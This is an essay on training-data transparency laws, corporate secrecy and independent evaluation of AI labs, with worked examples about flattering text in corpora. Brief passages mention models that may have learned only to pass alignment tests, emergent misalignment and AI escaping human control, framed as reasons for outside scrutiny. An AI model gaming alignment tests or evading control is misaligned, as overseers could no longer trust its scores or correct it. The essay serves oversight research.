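*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, 20 of them about data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the index became stricter and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the average would be about 49. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and training data was among the topics on which companies were most secretive. Open weights didn't guarantee a good score. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32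 and Alibaba 26, while IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history.

Many of the data indicators require companies to disclose only the five largest sources of a certain kind, such as licensed or synthetic text, so a company could satisfy them without helping anyone count flattering replies. Two indicators are closer to what researchers need. One covers whether a third party has direct access to the data, and the other covers whether the developer describes the data in enough detail for others to replicate it. Another indicator covers how much the training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate the model. Companies could measure this overlap themselves, but Wan and colleagues found that none discloses it adequately.

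Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover. Developers must give the sources, purpose, type and size of their datasets. They must say whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also explain how they processed the data, when they collected it, when they first used it and whether they used synthetic data. The law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, 2026).

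The resulting summaries are very general. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The European Commission's template is more specific than the California law in one respect, because it asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes early compliance with the two laws as broad and vague at best. Japan has taken a softer approach, issuing principles in August 2026 that urge AI companies to disclose their training data. The principles also cover foreign companies offering AI services in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose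 learning data* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and unconstitutionally takes property by forcing companies to reveal trade secrets. A district judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, so the law remains in effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' worry that a ruling for xAI could also undo other transparency laws.

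### Why a summary of sources isn't enough

Suppose two companies each train a model on 10 trillion tokens and report in identical summaries that they included public forums and filtered the data for quality. Flattering replies make up 2% of each company's forum text before filtering.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Forums' share of the text | 1% | 20% |
| Flattering replies that the filter removes | 80% | None |
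| Flattering text left in the corpus | 0.4 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |

The second model trains on 100 times as much flattering text as the first, but the summaries don't show the difference. A researcher would need the mixing weight, the filter rule and a count of flattering replies to estimate the amount of flattering text. The EU's list of domains would show which large forums a company had crawled, but not how many of their pages passed the filter or how often the model trained on each page.

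Orr points out that outsiders also don't know how companies' web crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Earlier research on crawlers found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr wants companies to disclose the reasons for their choices as well as the contents of their datasets. Orr's argument is mainly about accountability, but knowing the reasons would also help researchers find confounders. For example, user complaints might have led a company to change both its filter and its post-training.

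### The case for secrecy

Developers' main argument for secrecy is that their training data is a trade secret, and it is a serious argument. A good data mixture is expensive to find. The Olmo 3 developers trained many small models just to set the proportions, and a competitor could copy a published mixture for free. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI also says even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

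California replies that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state's attorney general also argues that the summaries help consumers choose between models, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. These are good arguments for requiring summaries, but they don't justify publishing mixing weights and filter rules, which researchers need more and competitors would probably value more.

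The conflict is smaller for many of the counts that matter to alignment. Knowing how much of a corpus consists of flattering replies or stories about murderous computers would hardly help a competitor build a better coding model.

Copyright lawsuits are another reason for secrecy. Orr says they have encouraged companies to hide how they create their datasets, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. A company's wish to avoid being sued isn't a good reason for the public to accept secrecy, but companies are unlikely to give researchers detailed answers that authors could use against them in court.

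A whole corpus may contain users' conversations and personal details from the web, so privacy is a strong argument against publishing it, but that argument applies only weakly to totals for large categories of text.

Companies also cite security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. For example, someone who knew a company's filter rules could write harmful pages that pass them. People who think AI is advancing too fast also have a reason to want training recipes kept secret, if publishing them helps other companies build powerful models sooner.

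In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief to the appeals court, the Knight Institute objects that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how AI systems work. The objection applies to security too, because outsiders can't judge whether a particular secret is dangerous if only the company knows what it is.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Companies could let a few outsiders examine confidential information and publish their conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators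 could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. Another source said that information a company considers a trade secret can also be evidence about a model's risks.

Both companies qualified this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, only to remove secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

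METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other AI developers advance faster. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. If an evaluator reported the cause of a disposition in this way, readers would learn the conclusion but couldn't check for confounders.

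Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a different problem in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). For an earlier risk report, METR had to show that each question it asked the companies was obviously connected to misalignment, and it couldn't ask them to describe their training process in detail. This makes surprising causes of misalignment hard to find. For example, before the experiments on emergent misalignment, an evaluator could hardly have justified a question about insecure code.

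Cotra would prefer a system proposed by AI Futures Project, in which everyone could see almost anything a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment they can run. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. Outsiders could then use nearly every method in the access table. Cotra concedes that this system would destroy very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on outside audits.

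In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra adds that it is too early to rely on audits alone, because there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. Whether it did is partly a question about training data, which outsiders can't investigate without access to that data.

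### Partial remedies

Several less drastic forms of access would each repair part of the argument from a corpus to a disposition.

| Remedy | Premises it could repair | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting service for the hidden corpus | Resemblance | Confounding and survival |
| Published data statistics | Resemblance, for the text they cover | Confounding and survival |
| Confidential audit | Resemblance, and partly no confounding and survival | Whether the auditor is right, since few others can check |
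| Fully open model as the test subject | All except transfer | Whether the closed model responds the same way |
| Data ablation by the developer | Resemblance, association and no confounding, and survival if it includes post-training | Transfer, if the test model is smaller |

With a counting service, a researcher would submit a phrase or a classifier, and the company would run it on the hidden corpus and return the number of matching documents, weighted by how often the model trained on each. Elazar and colleagues already have tools that count and search public corpora, but the developers of the leading closed models don't appear to offer anything similar for their own corpora.

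Such a service could leak information about individual documents. If an unusual sentence had a count of 1, its author would know that the company had used it. The company could refuse to report any count below 10,000, which would have little effect on research on dispositions because that research concerns large classes of text. But someone could still detect a single document by comparing the total for a large class with the total for the same class without that document. The company would also have to limit the number of queries or add a little random noise to its answers.

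Publishing statistics takes less infrastructure. Meta's report on the first LLaMA gave the mixing weights. A company could also publish the slope of its own log counts against those in a public corpus, across a set of subjects. Suppose this slope is 0.6, and a researcher using the public corpus finds that flattery rises by 0.30 points for every tenfold increase in flattering text on the same subjects. Dividing 0.30 by 0.6 gives 0.50, the slope the researcher would have found with the hidden corpus. This corrects for random mismatch and for filtering without revealing any documents. The correction doesn't help if the company also changed the model's behaviour in other ways on the subjects it filtered most.

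Confidential audits already exist, though not mainly to explain dispositions. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's and works with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators inside a company can watch models develop during training, so they could see whether a behaviour appears before or after post-training. It also says there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

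An auditor's independence may be limited too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It says the companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

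Fully open models give researchers the most freedom, but there are few of them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code, as the Allen Institute does for Olmo. Researchers can use such models to test almost any hypothesis about data, but the results may not apply to a closed assistant.

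Companies could probably do the most to support causal claims by running ablations at outsiders' request. Researchers would specify in advance which text to remove, what to replace it with, how to measure the behaviour and how many models to train. The company would use its own corpus and post-training, and publish the difference in behaviour with its margin of error. It wouldn't have to reveal its mixing weights or any documents.

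Tice and colleagues paid $35,000 for each full training run. At that price, training five models with the text and five without it would cost $350,000. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, so cost isn't a convincing reason to refuse experiments of this size. The same experiment on a model as large as Claude would cost far more.

No leading company seems to offer this regularly. The closest example is OpenAI's partial replication of Tice and colleagues' study, which the company published even though the results cast doubt on the original finding.
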